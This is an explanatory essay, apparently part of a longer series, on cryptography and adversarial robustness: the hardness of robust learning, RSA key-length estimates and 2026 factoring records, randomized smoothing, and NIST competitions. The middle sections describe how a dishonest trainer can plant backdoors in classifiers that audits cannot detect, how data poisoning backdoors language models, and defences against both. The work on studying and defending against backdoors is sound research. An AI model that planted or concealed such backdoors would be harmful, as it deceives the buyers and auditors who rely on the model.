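The rules in Kearns and Valiant's theorem are hard to learn even without an attacker, but in image classification, developers can easily train an accurate classifier and struggle only to train a robust one. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) lists four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet. The paper adds that a robust classifier might exist but take too long to run.

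Two results on how much data robust learning needs appear to conflict because they use different definitions of a win from step one. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves that without assumptions about the distribution, no polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any non-trivial class robustly, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. In the first paper, the classifier must match the original input's label, and the learner only has to do about as well as the best classifier in the class. In the second, the classifier must match the altered input's true label, which the examples may never reveal. Suppose the first two bits of every natural input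 are equal, and the label copies one of them. Examples can't show which one, but an attacker who flips either bit creates an input on which the two possible rules disagree. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, the attacker can make it fail at least half the time under one of the two rules.

Bubeck and colleagues built a classification task whose difficulty is computational. Each input is a string of bits with one extra bit in front. Half the strings are truly random, and the rest come from a pseudorandom generator, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random. The extra bit reveals which kind of string follows, so a classifier that copies it is always right. An attacker can overwrite that bit, which forces the classifier to tell random strings from pseudorandom ones.

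A robust classifier exists because the generator's outputs are rare. Suppose the generator stretches 500 random bits to 1,000, so it has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Fewer than one random string in two billion is within 100 bit flips of any output. A classifier with unlimited time could therefore label every string within 50 flips of an output "pseudorandom", and an attacker limited to 50 flips would almost never fool it.

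The generator in the paper also has a trapdoor. Anyone who knows the prime factors of a modulus n can recognise its outputs quickly, but the learner doesn't know the factors. The theorem rests on the quadratic residuosity assumption, that without the factors it is hard to tell squares modulo n from certain other numbers. If this assumption holds, every polynomial-time learner produces a classifier whose robust accuracy (its accuracy under attack) is close to chance on some version of the task.

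*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, identifies a weakness in this example. The trapdoor recognises only undamaged outputs, so a classifier that uses it must undo the attacker's changes by trial and error. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 8 trillion ways to flip five bits and about 10⁸⁵ ways to flip fifty. The efficient classifier can therefore tolerate only a constant number of flips, and finding one that tolerates more seems to require progress on open questions in number theory. Degwekar and colleagues solved the problem with error-correcting codes and also varied the assumptions.

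| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | quadratic residuosity | a highly robust classifier exists, but no efficient learner can find a robust one | telling random strings from pseudorandom ones |
| Degwekar and colleagues, first theorem | some functions are hard to compute on average, which is provable | a robust classifier exists, but no efficient classifier is robust | checking a hard function's value |
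| Degwekar and colleagues, second theorem | one-way functions exist | an efficient classifier can tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find a robust one | checking a bit computed with a secret key |
| Degwekar and colleagues, third theorem | learning parity with noise is hard | an efficient classifier can tolerate about √m changes to m bits, but no efficient learner can find a robust one | telling codewords from codewords with every bit flipped |

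In all four tasks, an efficient classifier can be accurate when there is no attacker. In the first three, it can do this by reading an extra bit that reveals the label. Once the attacker removes that bit, the learner faces a problem that would have been just as hard with no attacker and no extra bit. The second theorem's task is essentially a problem of the kind Kearns and Valiant studied, with the label added to each input.

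The third theorem of Degwekar and colleagues describes something closer to an ordinary adversarial input. Its inputs are codewords, which satisfy a set of linear equations, so a learner can classify them by solving those equations. The attacker flips a small number of bits at random. Recovering the pattern is then an instance of *learning parity with noise*, the single-bit version of learning with errors, and no efficient learner does better than chance. The attacker doesn't need to study the classifier. Degwekar and colleagues consider this task more natural because coding theorists had already studied it for other reasons, but its inputs are still very different from photographs.

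### When failure would be a discovery

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a task has a robust classifier that is right at least 90 per cent of the time under attack, but a single efficient attacker can alter the inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Then one-way functions exist.

The proof concerns the two classes of input after the attacker has altered them. They must be very different collections of strings, because the robust classifier can tell them apart, but they must look nearly the same to anyone with limited time, because no efficient learner can do so. By a standard result, two such collections can be turned into a one-way function. Under further conditions, including that a learner can generate new examples, the task would also provide a weak form of public-key encryption, with the robust classifier as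 the decryption key.

The "win-win" of the title is that either developers can find a robust classifier efficiently or cryptographers gain a new source of hard problems. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if ordinary image classification contained cryptography. They suggest that an efficient learning algorithm may exist for natural tasks and that researchers haven't found it yet, since people seem to recognise altered photographs robustly.

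Their optimism depends on a strict definition of failure. The theorem requires a single attacker that defeats every efficient learner, whereas real attackers usually study one model and look for changes that fool it. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to derive one-way functions if each classifier fails only against an attacker that can query it. Robust image classification could remain infeasible in this weaker sense without yielding any cryptographic tools.

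Computation is less of an obstacle for at least one idealised distribution, the Gaussian. Lange and colleagues point out that robust rules are easier to learn when the inputs are Gaussian, because their decision boundaries have little surface area. The algorithm from Lange and colleagues described in step three means that tasks like the one Bubeck and colleagues built can't exist for Gaussian inputs if the required robustness and accuracy are fixed.

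### Models that pass every efficient test

People who buy a model instead of training it also have to trust whoever trained it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back, but it can't so easily find out whether the company has kept a *backdoor*, a secret that lets its holder change any application slightly and get the decision they want.

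A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the company's classifier from an honestly trained one with more than negligible advantage. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier trained by any method, and the backdoor will be undetectable to an auditor with black-box access. An auditor who reads the parameters might notice something odd, but still couldn't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and honestly trained classifiers give different answers. Someone without the key couldn't efficiently make new altered inputs, even after seeing some.

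Suppose the honest training method produces a perfectly robust classifier. In the backdoored version, every input has an adversarial input close to it, but efficient attackers can't find any, even with full access to the parameters. Testers would measure the same robust accuracy for both.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability for a much narrower set of models. If lattice problems are hard in the worst case, an auditor with limited time can't detect the backdoor even with all the parameters and the training data. This theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features. A similar one applies to random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that sparse patterns are hard to find in noisy data. Step seven discusses results from 2026 that are relevant to some lattice assumptions.

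Undetectable backdoors also limit robustness certificates. A sound method issues only true certificates, so it must not issue one if there is an adversarial input within the stated distance. If the method can't distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, it must refuse almost all the honest ones too, and the owner of an honest, robust model may be unable to get a certificate.

The white-box theorem in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has an important limitation, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out. In the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs that are even stronger than the trainer's. The same method must also work on the honest networks, because otherwise an auditor could use it to distinguish them from the backdoored ones, so the honest networks aren't robust either. The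 theorem still shows that an auditor can't detect the tampering, but it doesn't provide an example of a fragile network that passes for a robust one.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a trainer can have a real advantage over everyone else, although for a different kind of adversarial input, the pairs mentioned in step two that a network maps to nearly identical outputs. Such a pair could, for example, make a system treat a stranger's photograph as a match. The theorem covers deep networks under three conditions:

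- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The trainer can produce close pairs for any input. Under standard lattice assumptions, no efficient attacker can find pairs nearly as close. The trainer's advantage grows exponentially with the amount of compression.

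The paper's main addition is that the backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, so giving the auditor more computing power barely helps. The parameters of honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution. If the first layer compresses a million numbers to a hundred, any auditor's advantage is at most about 1 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is small, though not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Close pairs exist in every network of this kind, so the trainer only has to hide that they know where one is.

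Bogdanov and colleagues find it remarkable that random compression, a common tool in machine learning, contains a cryptographic problem that nobody deliberately put there. This complicates Degwekar and colleagues' optimism but doesn't refute it, because the hardness comes from a random layer in the network, not from the task of recognising photographs.

Theorists have proved related limits for language models, showing that under cryptographic assumptions no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt for some models.

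### Removing what nobody can detect

A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it is there. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that averaging a classifier's answers over randomly perturbed copies of an input limits how much a small change to that input can affect the result. If the correct labels and the input distribution are smooth enough, this reduces accuracy only slightly. But the buyer has to choose how much noise to add, and a dishonest trainer who knows the amount can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes. Adding more noise to stop it eventually makes the classifier useless.

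Another method uses the trick from step two that turns one RSA ciphertext into a random one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove some backdoors by asking the model about other inputs and combining its answers. For example, suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input in modular arithmetic. To find the answer for x, the buyer picks a random r, asks about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own is random, so the trainer can't steer it towards the backdoor. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, whatever x is.

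The defence needs no access to the parameters, but it depends on the structure of the correct labels. No similar trick is known for photographs (see step two), so the method offers little help with ordinary image classifiers.

The buyer could also ask for a proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. Such proofs exist, but they require much more computation than training alone, and they must cover the random numbers as well as the data and the program. They don't help when the buyer is paying for the company's expertise and doesn't know what the right procedure is.

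### What poisoned training data cannot hide

Many developers train their own models but use data from strangers, some of whom may have planted misleading examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of such examples can't get the kind of advantage a cryptographic key provides.

A backdoor of this kind depends on a secret rule that determines which inputs trigger it. The model can learn the rule only from labelled examples, so a training run that installs the rule has learned it. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule just as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, as decryption was for Kearns and Valiant's eavesdropper, the attacker can't install it by training.

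Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one secret rule that is easy to learn and one that is hard. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new inputs, and the defender recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. On the hard rule, both accuracies stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance, even though the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

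The theorem assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has representative examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. In practice the defender may not know that a backdoor exists, let alone have thousands of examples. Kaneko also used an existing search method to find likely triggers in the model. This worked for moderately complex rules but failed in most runs on the most complicated rule tested. So getting the examples can still be very hard, even though learning from them is no harder for the defender than for the attacker.

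The theorem also does not cover attackers who can choose the model's parameters, influence the randomness of training, or tailor the planted inputs to the secret rule, so it does not apply to the backdoors in the 2022 and July 2026 papers. A developer who controls the training process has more reason to be reassured by it than a bank that receives a finished model.

### Are the hard tasks too artificial to matter?

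A fair objection is that theorists built the hardness into these tasks by using pseudorandom strings, which cryptographers designed to be hard to classify. Images of cats and frogs weren't designed that way, so the results on learning give little reason to think that robust image classification is computationally infeasible. Degwekar and colleagues themselves suspect that it is feasible.

But even an artificial example is enough to show that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient training method can produce a robust classifier for every task that has one. So a developer who wants to prove that a method works must state what is special about the data. Gourdeau and colleagues did this in a small example, using rules that output 1 only if every bit on a certain list is 1. No method can learn these rules robustly for every distribution, but an efficient one can if the distribution is reasonably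 even and the attacker can flip only about log n of the n bits. For photographs, nobody knows which property to assume.

The objection is weaker against the results on auditing, because in those an opponent chooses the model. A dishonest supplier can deliberately put a cryptographic problem into a classifier, however artificial the problem is, even though photographs are unlikely to contain one by accident. A defender who can read the model's parameters may still be able to find the backdoor. The theorem that covers every training method doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is hidden from such a defender, and the theorems that do guarantee this cover only certain kinds of network. These limits don't help a buyer who relies on testing alone. To rule out a backdoor, that buyer also needs evidence of how the supplier trained the model, including where its random numbers came from.

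## Step five: set the margin of safety

The designer has to choose the size of n separately from the reduction, because the proof in step three applies to 77, which anyone can factor, as well as to a number with 600 digits. To do this, they estimate how much work the best known attack needs at each key length, decide how much work is out of reach, and add a margin in case attacks improve.

RSA's key length is a *security parameter*, a number that the defender raises to make attacks require much more computation while adding little for honest users. How well this works depends on how fast the required computation grows for attackers and for honest users.

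### What a longer key costs each side

The *number field sieve* is the fastest known factoring method for numbers above about 10¹⁰⁰ (Cook, 2025, *Time needed to factor large integers*). It dates from 1990 and "easily fills a one-semester graduate course" (Thomé, 2024, *Large-scale computations for PKC*). The sieve collects a huge number of arithmetic relations and combines them into two squares that are equal modulo n. A greatest common divisor then gives a factor, as it did with 9² and 2² for 77.

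Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, give the running time as

exp((64/9)^(1/3) × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3) × (1 + o(1))).

The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and this estimate leaves it out. For a 1024-bit n, ln n is about 710 and its cube root is 8.92. The two-thirds power of ln ln n is 3.51, and the constant in front is 1.923. The product of these three numbers is 60.1, and e^60.1 is about 2⁸⁷. For 2048 bits the product is 81.0, which gives about 2¹¹⁷. Going from 1024 to 2048 bits therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about 2³⁰, or a billion.

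The receiver's work grows far less. Decryption takes about one squaring for each binary digit of the private exponent, so doubling the key length doubles the number of squarings. It also doubles the length of the numbers being squared, so each squaring takes four times as many digit-by-digit multiplications by the schoolbook method. Decryption therefore becomes about eight times slower. Doubling the key length again, to 4096 bits, slows decryption by another factor of eight and increases the attacker's work by another factor of more than 800 billion.

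Key length is an even better parameter in a good secret-key cipher, because each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. With RSA, the exponent of the attacker's work grows only a little faster than the cube root of the key length, so raising that work from 2¹¹⁷ to 2²³⁴ would require a key of nearly 11,000 bits.

### How much to trust the estimate

Standards bodies rate keys in *bits of strength*. A key has k bits of strength if breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2ᵏ keys of a secret-key cipher.

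| RSA key length | Sieve formula without o(1) | Usual strength rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 2⁸⁷ steps | 80 bits |
| 2048 bits | 2¹¹⁷ steps | 112 bits |
| 3072 bits | 2¹³⁹ steps | 128 bits |

The ratings are lower partly because the formula doesn't define a "step". Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same formula but subtracts about 6.8 from the exponent, which gives 80 bits for the first key and 110 for the second. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, puts a 2048-bit key at 107 bits. Estimates for a 2048-bit key therefore differ by a factor of about a thousand.

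Boudot and colleagues warn that the o(1) term makes the formula quite inaccurate, because it sits in the exponent. If the term were 0.05 at 2048 bits, the attack would take about 57 times as long as it would if the term were zero. The formula is more useful for comparing keys of similar length, since the term should be nearly the same for both.

For decades the formula also rested on unproved assumptions about how often certain numbers have only small prime factors, although experiments agreed with it. In November 2026 Google Research published six AI-generated papers on the subject. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) cites Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, as saying that the papers proved the sieve's running time without those assumptions and left the basis for recommended key lengths unchanged. The proof covers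 only the sieve, but RSA's security also depends on every other method being at least as slow, which nobody has proved. Step seven discusses undisclosed findings from 2026 that may lower the estimates.

### The records of September 2026

Factoring records are a check on the formula. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of challenge numbers. Some are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits, so RSA-260 has 260 digits and RSA-896 has 896 bits.

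| Number | Length | Factored | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | December 2019 | about 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year, so only figures in the same unit can be compared. The formula predicts that RSA-250 should take 2.7 times as much work as RSA-240, which matches the reported ratio. It predicts a ratio of 2.6 between RSA-896 and RSA-260, and the reported ratio is 2.2. That is good agreement for a formula with an unknown correction, but two comparisons over a range of 100 bits can't confirm an extrapolation to 2048 bits.

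Most of the work can run in parallel. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) attributes 2,450 of the 2,700 core-years to sieving, which the factoring team spread over tens of thousands of machines for a few months.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on GPUs. He used spare capacity, which he estimated would have cost about $400,000 at market prices. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that he would expect RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, or about 8,000 core-years. If so, each of Lu's GPUs did the work of about 600 processor cores.

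The next record came sixteen days later from Steve Weis, the cryptographer from the 2023 podcast. Weis, now at Anthropic, used its model Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The computation took ten days, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks such records, describes the year's results as faster engineering, not a mathematical advance. In November Lu also factored RSA-270, which is one bit shorter than RSA-896.

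By the formula, a 1024-bit key should take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. At the price Lu gave, that would cost about $27 million, which a government or a large company could afford. Cryptographers had already concluded some twenty years ago that a purpose-built machine costing well under a billion dollars could break such a key in a year. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents made 1024-bit keys even cheaper to attack but left longer keys secure, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

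Breaking a 2048-bit key should take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work as breaking RSA-896, or 10¹² GPU-years. At the same price, it would cost a few hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. The extrapolation ignores memory and communication between machines, so it could be wrong by a large factor, but no plausible correction would make the attack affordable with the sieve.

RSA's margin of safety has already absorbed a lot of progress in factoring. The 200-digit numbers that Rivest and colleagues recommended in 1978 are now 70 digits shorter than the record. RSA's users responded by choosing longer keys, without changing the system or its proofs. Longer keys protect only those who use them. A $2,000 network switch that Boudot and colleagues bought in 2018 came with a 768-bit key, although researchers had factored a number of that length in 2009.

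### Does a classifier have a key length?

For a classifier, the equivalent of RSA's key length would be a number that the developer could raise to make adversarial inputs much harder to find, with a modest increase in computation and a modest loss of accuracy.

Shi and colleagues' defence from step two comes close in theory. If a change to a photograph has probability δ = 0.4 of failing to fool any given network, and the classifier tolerates a fraction r = 0.1 of wrong answers, about 4,400 networks would lower the bound on the attacker's success to 2⁻¹²⁸. The defender's computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, M, while the bound falls exponentially, which is a better trade-off for the defender than RSA's.

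But a larger M helps the defender only if δ/2 already exceeds r. If δ is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the gap between them disappears, and the bound is 1 no matter how many networks the defender trains. The frog problem in step two suggests that δ is sometimes low.

Garg and colleagues' signed photographs have a real security parameter, the length of the signature key. A longer key makes the signature harder to forge but doesn't make the underlying classifier more robust to adversarial inputs.

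Another candidate is the computation used to train a network on adversarial inputs, which a developer can increase with larger networks and more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slowly with scale, and their fitted curves levelled off near 90 per cent. On that evidence, extra computation helps, but no amount of it would reduce the attacker's success rate to one in a million.

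### Randomized smoothing

Some classifiers come with a guarantee whose size the developer can adjust. *Randomized smoothing* produces such guarantees, called robustness certificates, by averaging a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input, as a buyer did in step four to disable a backdoor. The standard analysis is Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

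The developer starts with any classifier F. To label a photograph, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and runs F on all of them. It returns the most common label. Suppose F labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "cat", where p is more than one half. An attacker changes the photograph by an amount with L2 length ε. We want to know how far the share labeled "cat" can fall.

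The noisy copies of the original form a cloud of points around it, and those of the altered photograph form an identical cloud centred a distance ε away. If ε is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, and F gives the same answer for any point in the overlap, whichever cloud it came from.

The worst possible F would return "cat" only where the first cloud is densest relative to the second, so that the attacker's shift removes as many "cat" votes as possible. The ratio between the two densities depends only on how far a point lies along the line from the original to the altered photograph, so this F has a flat boundary at right angles to that line, with "cat" on the original's side. Any other region containing a share p of the first cloud would leave out some points on the original's side of the boundary and include some on the far side, where the second cloud is relatively denser,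 so "cat" would keep more of its votes after the shift.

Only the position along the line matters now, and in that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies less than z standard deviations above its centre, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. For a share p of the first cloud to fall on the near side, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original. Its distance from the altered photograph is then σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε, so the share of "cat" answers after the attack is at least

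Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

This is more than one half as long as ε is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Within the radius R, "cat" keeps its majority, so the label cannot change. Cullen and colleagues give a slightly stronger version that also uses q, the share of the second most common label. Its radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2, which equals R when all the remaining votes go to one label.

If σ = 0.5, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. Turning a single white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, which is an L2 distance of √3, or 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover even that change. It covers only changes that are very faint or confined to a few values. Step one described the other problems with judging changes by distance.

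The result is a theorem that needs no hardness assumption. It holds against attackers with unlimited computing power, so a fast algorithm for factoring, or for any other problem, would not affect it. In this respect it is stronger than any guarantee RSA offers. But the formula gives no certificate if no label gets more than half the votes on a photograph, and even a certified photograph may have the wrong label.

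### What more noise and more samples buy

Nobody can compute p exactly, because there are infinitely many noisy copies. Instead, the developer runs F on a sample and calculates a lower bound on p that is very likely to hold. Suppose F labels all 100,000 copies in a sample "cat", and the developer accepts a 0.1 per cent risk that the bound is wrong. The chance of getting 100,000 "cat" labels in a row is p^100,000. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound of 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.8. No certificate from this sample can therefore exceed 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5, even if F would label every possible noisy copy "cat".

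Using ten million samples takes a hundred times as much work but raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 4.8σ. In contrast, eight times as much work for RSA's users makes the attack a billion times harder.

However, the developer can use an error rate as low as a cryptographer's. Cutting the risk of a false certificate from 0.1 per cent to 2⁻¹²⁸, while keeping the original 100,000 copies, lowers the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 3.1σ. The error rate therefore behaves much like a key length, but lowering it protects against an unlucky sample, not against an attacker who can make changes larger than R.

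The remaining option is to raise σ, since R is proportional to it if p stays the same. But p usually falls, because noisier photographs are harder to recognise. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced p from 0.99 to 0.90, the radius would rise only from 1.16 to 1.28. If p fell to 0.85, the radius would shrink to 1.04. Raising σ also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers labelled 67 per cent of these correctly with σ = 0.25, 57 per cent with σ = 0.5 and 44 per cent with σ = 1. A larger margin therefore gives honest users more wrong answers, whereas a longer RSA key slows them down only a little and never makes a message decrypt incorrectly.

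Other methods issue certificates without sampling. *Interval bound propagation* follows the range of possible values through the network. Suppose a ReLU computes 2a − b, and the attacker can move a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The method passes such ranges from layer to layer. It issues a certificate if the lowest possible score for the current label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label. The ranges tend to become too wide because the method ignores that two values may be unable to reach their extremes together. Developers have to train the network specially to keep the ranges narrow. Cullen and colleagues consider such methods infeasible for complex networks or large inputs.

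A third approach bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly its outputs can change anywhere. Cullen and colleagues note that this can be ten times faster than smoothing but works with fewer kinds of network and often gives smaller certificates.

### How accurate are robust classifiers?

Researchers report two kinds of robust accuracy. *Empirical* robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried, so a better attack can lower it. *Certified* robust accuracy is the share classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. A better attack can't lower this figure, but a better certification method may raise it.

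The best-known empirical benchmark uses CIFAR-10 photographs, lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model scored about 74 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent on unaltered photographs. They estimated that people would also level off near 90 per cent on this test, because some of the altered photographs no longer match their labels.

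A common test of certified accuracy is ImageNet with an L2 radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent in 2019. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71 per cent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. Later methods may have improved on these scores. But turning one white pixel black moves an image more than three times the 0.5 radius, so even a perfect score would be a modest guarantee.

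### 2⁻¹²⁸ and 2⁻¹

These figures lead back to the comparison in step one, which Carlini credits to Evans. In it, cryptographers aim for an attack success probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ and count 2⁻¹²⁷ as a break, while machine learning starts near 2⁻¹. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) has a similar table that also compares the fields' attitudes to proof. It lists proofs as "required" in cryptography, "common" in system security, and "making progress?" in adversarial machine learning.

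Cryptography leaves far more room for attacks to improve than adversarial defence does. If attackers became a million times more successful, a system designed to limit their chance of success to 2⁻¹²⁸ would still hold it to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸, whereas a defence at 2⁻¹ would fail completely if they became twice as successful. Cryptographers can therefore treat a small loss as an early warning and replace the system before anyone can exploit the weakness, but developers of classifiers get no such warning. AutoAttack fools Bartoldson and colleagues' model on 26 per cent of photographs, or about 2⁻², so the margin had not grown much by 2024.

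But the two numbers measure different things. The figure of 2⁻¹²⁸ is the chance that a single guess at a 128-bit key is right, and more guesses raise the attacker's chance of success. After 2⁴⁰ guesses, it is 2⁻⁸⁸. The classifier's figure is the share of photographs on which an attack works after all its attempts. Running the same attack again on the photographs where it failed may achieve nothing.

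An attacker who can choose the photograph does much better than average. Evans reported that a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 took an average of 82 steps per photograph, but only 3.6 for the twenty easiest. Random RSA keys of the same length don't seem to vary like this in how hard they are to break, so for RSA the average difficulty is a better guide to any particular user's risk.

The two numbers also rest on different evidence. Cryptographers calculate the 2⁻¹²⁸ success rate rather than measure it, assuming that no attack is much better than the best one they know. The classifier's 2⁻¹ comes from running attacks and counting how many succeed. It needs no hardness assumption, but it is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. Certified accuracy gives an upper limit on the attacker's success rate, but only within the stated radius.

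Finally, classifiers make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. One that mislabels 5 per cent of ordinary photographs can't get below about 2⁻⁴ on Evans's scale, however secure it is. Garg and colleagues' bound in step three avoids this problem by separating the ordinary error, 0.05, from the chance of forging a signature, which the designer can make as small as they like with a longer key. It would be fairer to judge a classifier by the error the attacker adds. For Bartoldson and colleagues' model, that is about 20 percentage points, or one photograph in five. In the comparison Carlini credits to Evans, a computer system counts as broken even if attacks succeed only one time in a million.

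## Step six: let others try to break it

A safety margin calculated from the best known attack is reliable only if people have searched hard for better attacks. Designers are unlikely to find these alone, because they have already fixed every flaw they know how to look for. So cryptographers publish the full design, let other people attack it, and trust it more the longer it survives.

A design's survival is evidence of strength only if attackers would probably have found any weakness. A cipher that nobody has studied may be unbroken and still weak. To judge how strong the evidence is, we need to know how many weak designs survive the same scrutiny, which we can count in public competitions.

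### Two public competitions

In 1997 NIST announced an open competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard with a new *block cipher*, a secret-key cipher that scrambles data one fixed-size block at a time. Fifty cryptographers submitted 15 designs, according to the website *Cryptographic competitions*. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) recounts an estimate that about a third of the designs were broken within twelve months. NIST narrowed the field to five and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, to become the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

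NIST began a larger process in 2016 to find replacements for RSA and similar systems, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. It posted 69 complete entries in 2017. Bernstein, who had entered several designs and has often criticised NIST, counted how many were known to be broken by November 2023. He counted an entry as broken if a published attack made its smallest proposed version easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. He treated doubtful cases as unbroken, so the true number may be higher.

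| Group of entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complete entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round, January 2019 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

For 20 of the 33, someone had demonstrated the attack on a computer. One attack ran faster than the designers' own software. For the other 13, Bernstein relied on estimates of how much computation the attack would take. In the mildest break, the attack needed about 1/128 of the computation set as the security target, which was still far too much to carry out.

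Just over a year of public attack caught 21 of the 33 designs now known to be weak. (Bernstein says 20 in one place but lists 21.) Of all the entries, 48 per cent are now known to be weak, compared with 25 per cent of those that survived the first round. Surviving that round was therefore evidence of security, but trusting an entry on that basis would have been wrong at least a quarter of the time. One entry was broken more than four years after publication, a few weeks after NIST had advanced it to the fourth round.

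NIST would have had a lower failure rate if it had kept every design that was still unbroken. It kept 10 of the 12 designs that later failed, but only 18 of the other 36. Bernstein calculated that choosing at random would give a result this bad less than 1% of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may also be weaker, or that attackers concentrated on the designs NIST had picked. His calculation treats the failures as independent, which he acknowledges is unrealistic. The ten failures came from only six lines of attack, one of which broke four related designs. Still, his second explanation could apply to any record of this kind, since a design can look safe only because people have stopped trying to break it.

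### A cipher that rests on no hard problem

Most entries in NIST's second process relied on a mathematical problem, as RSA does, but AES does not. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Carlini described how cryptographers arrive at such a cipher. They start with a design that seems sensible, try every known attack on it, change whatever part an attack exploits, and repeat this for 20 years until, in his words, "you end up with AES".

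AES follows general design principles. With a 128-bit key, it repeats a few simple operations over ten rounds, each of which substitutes bytes, mixes them together and adds key material. No single round is secure on its own, and nobody has reduced factoring, or any other famous problem, to breaking all ten.

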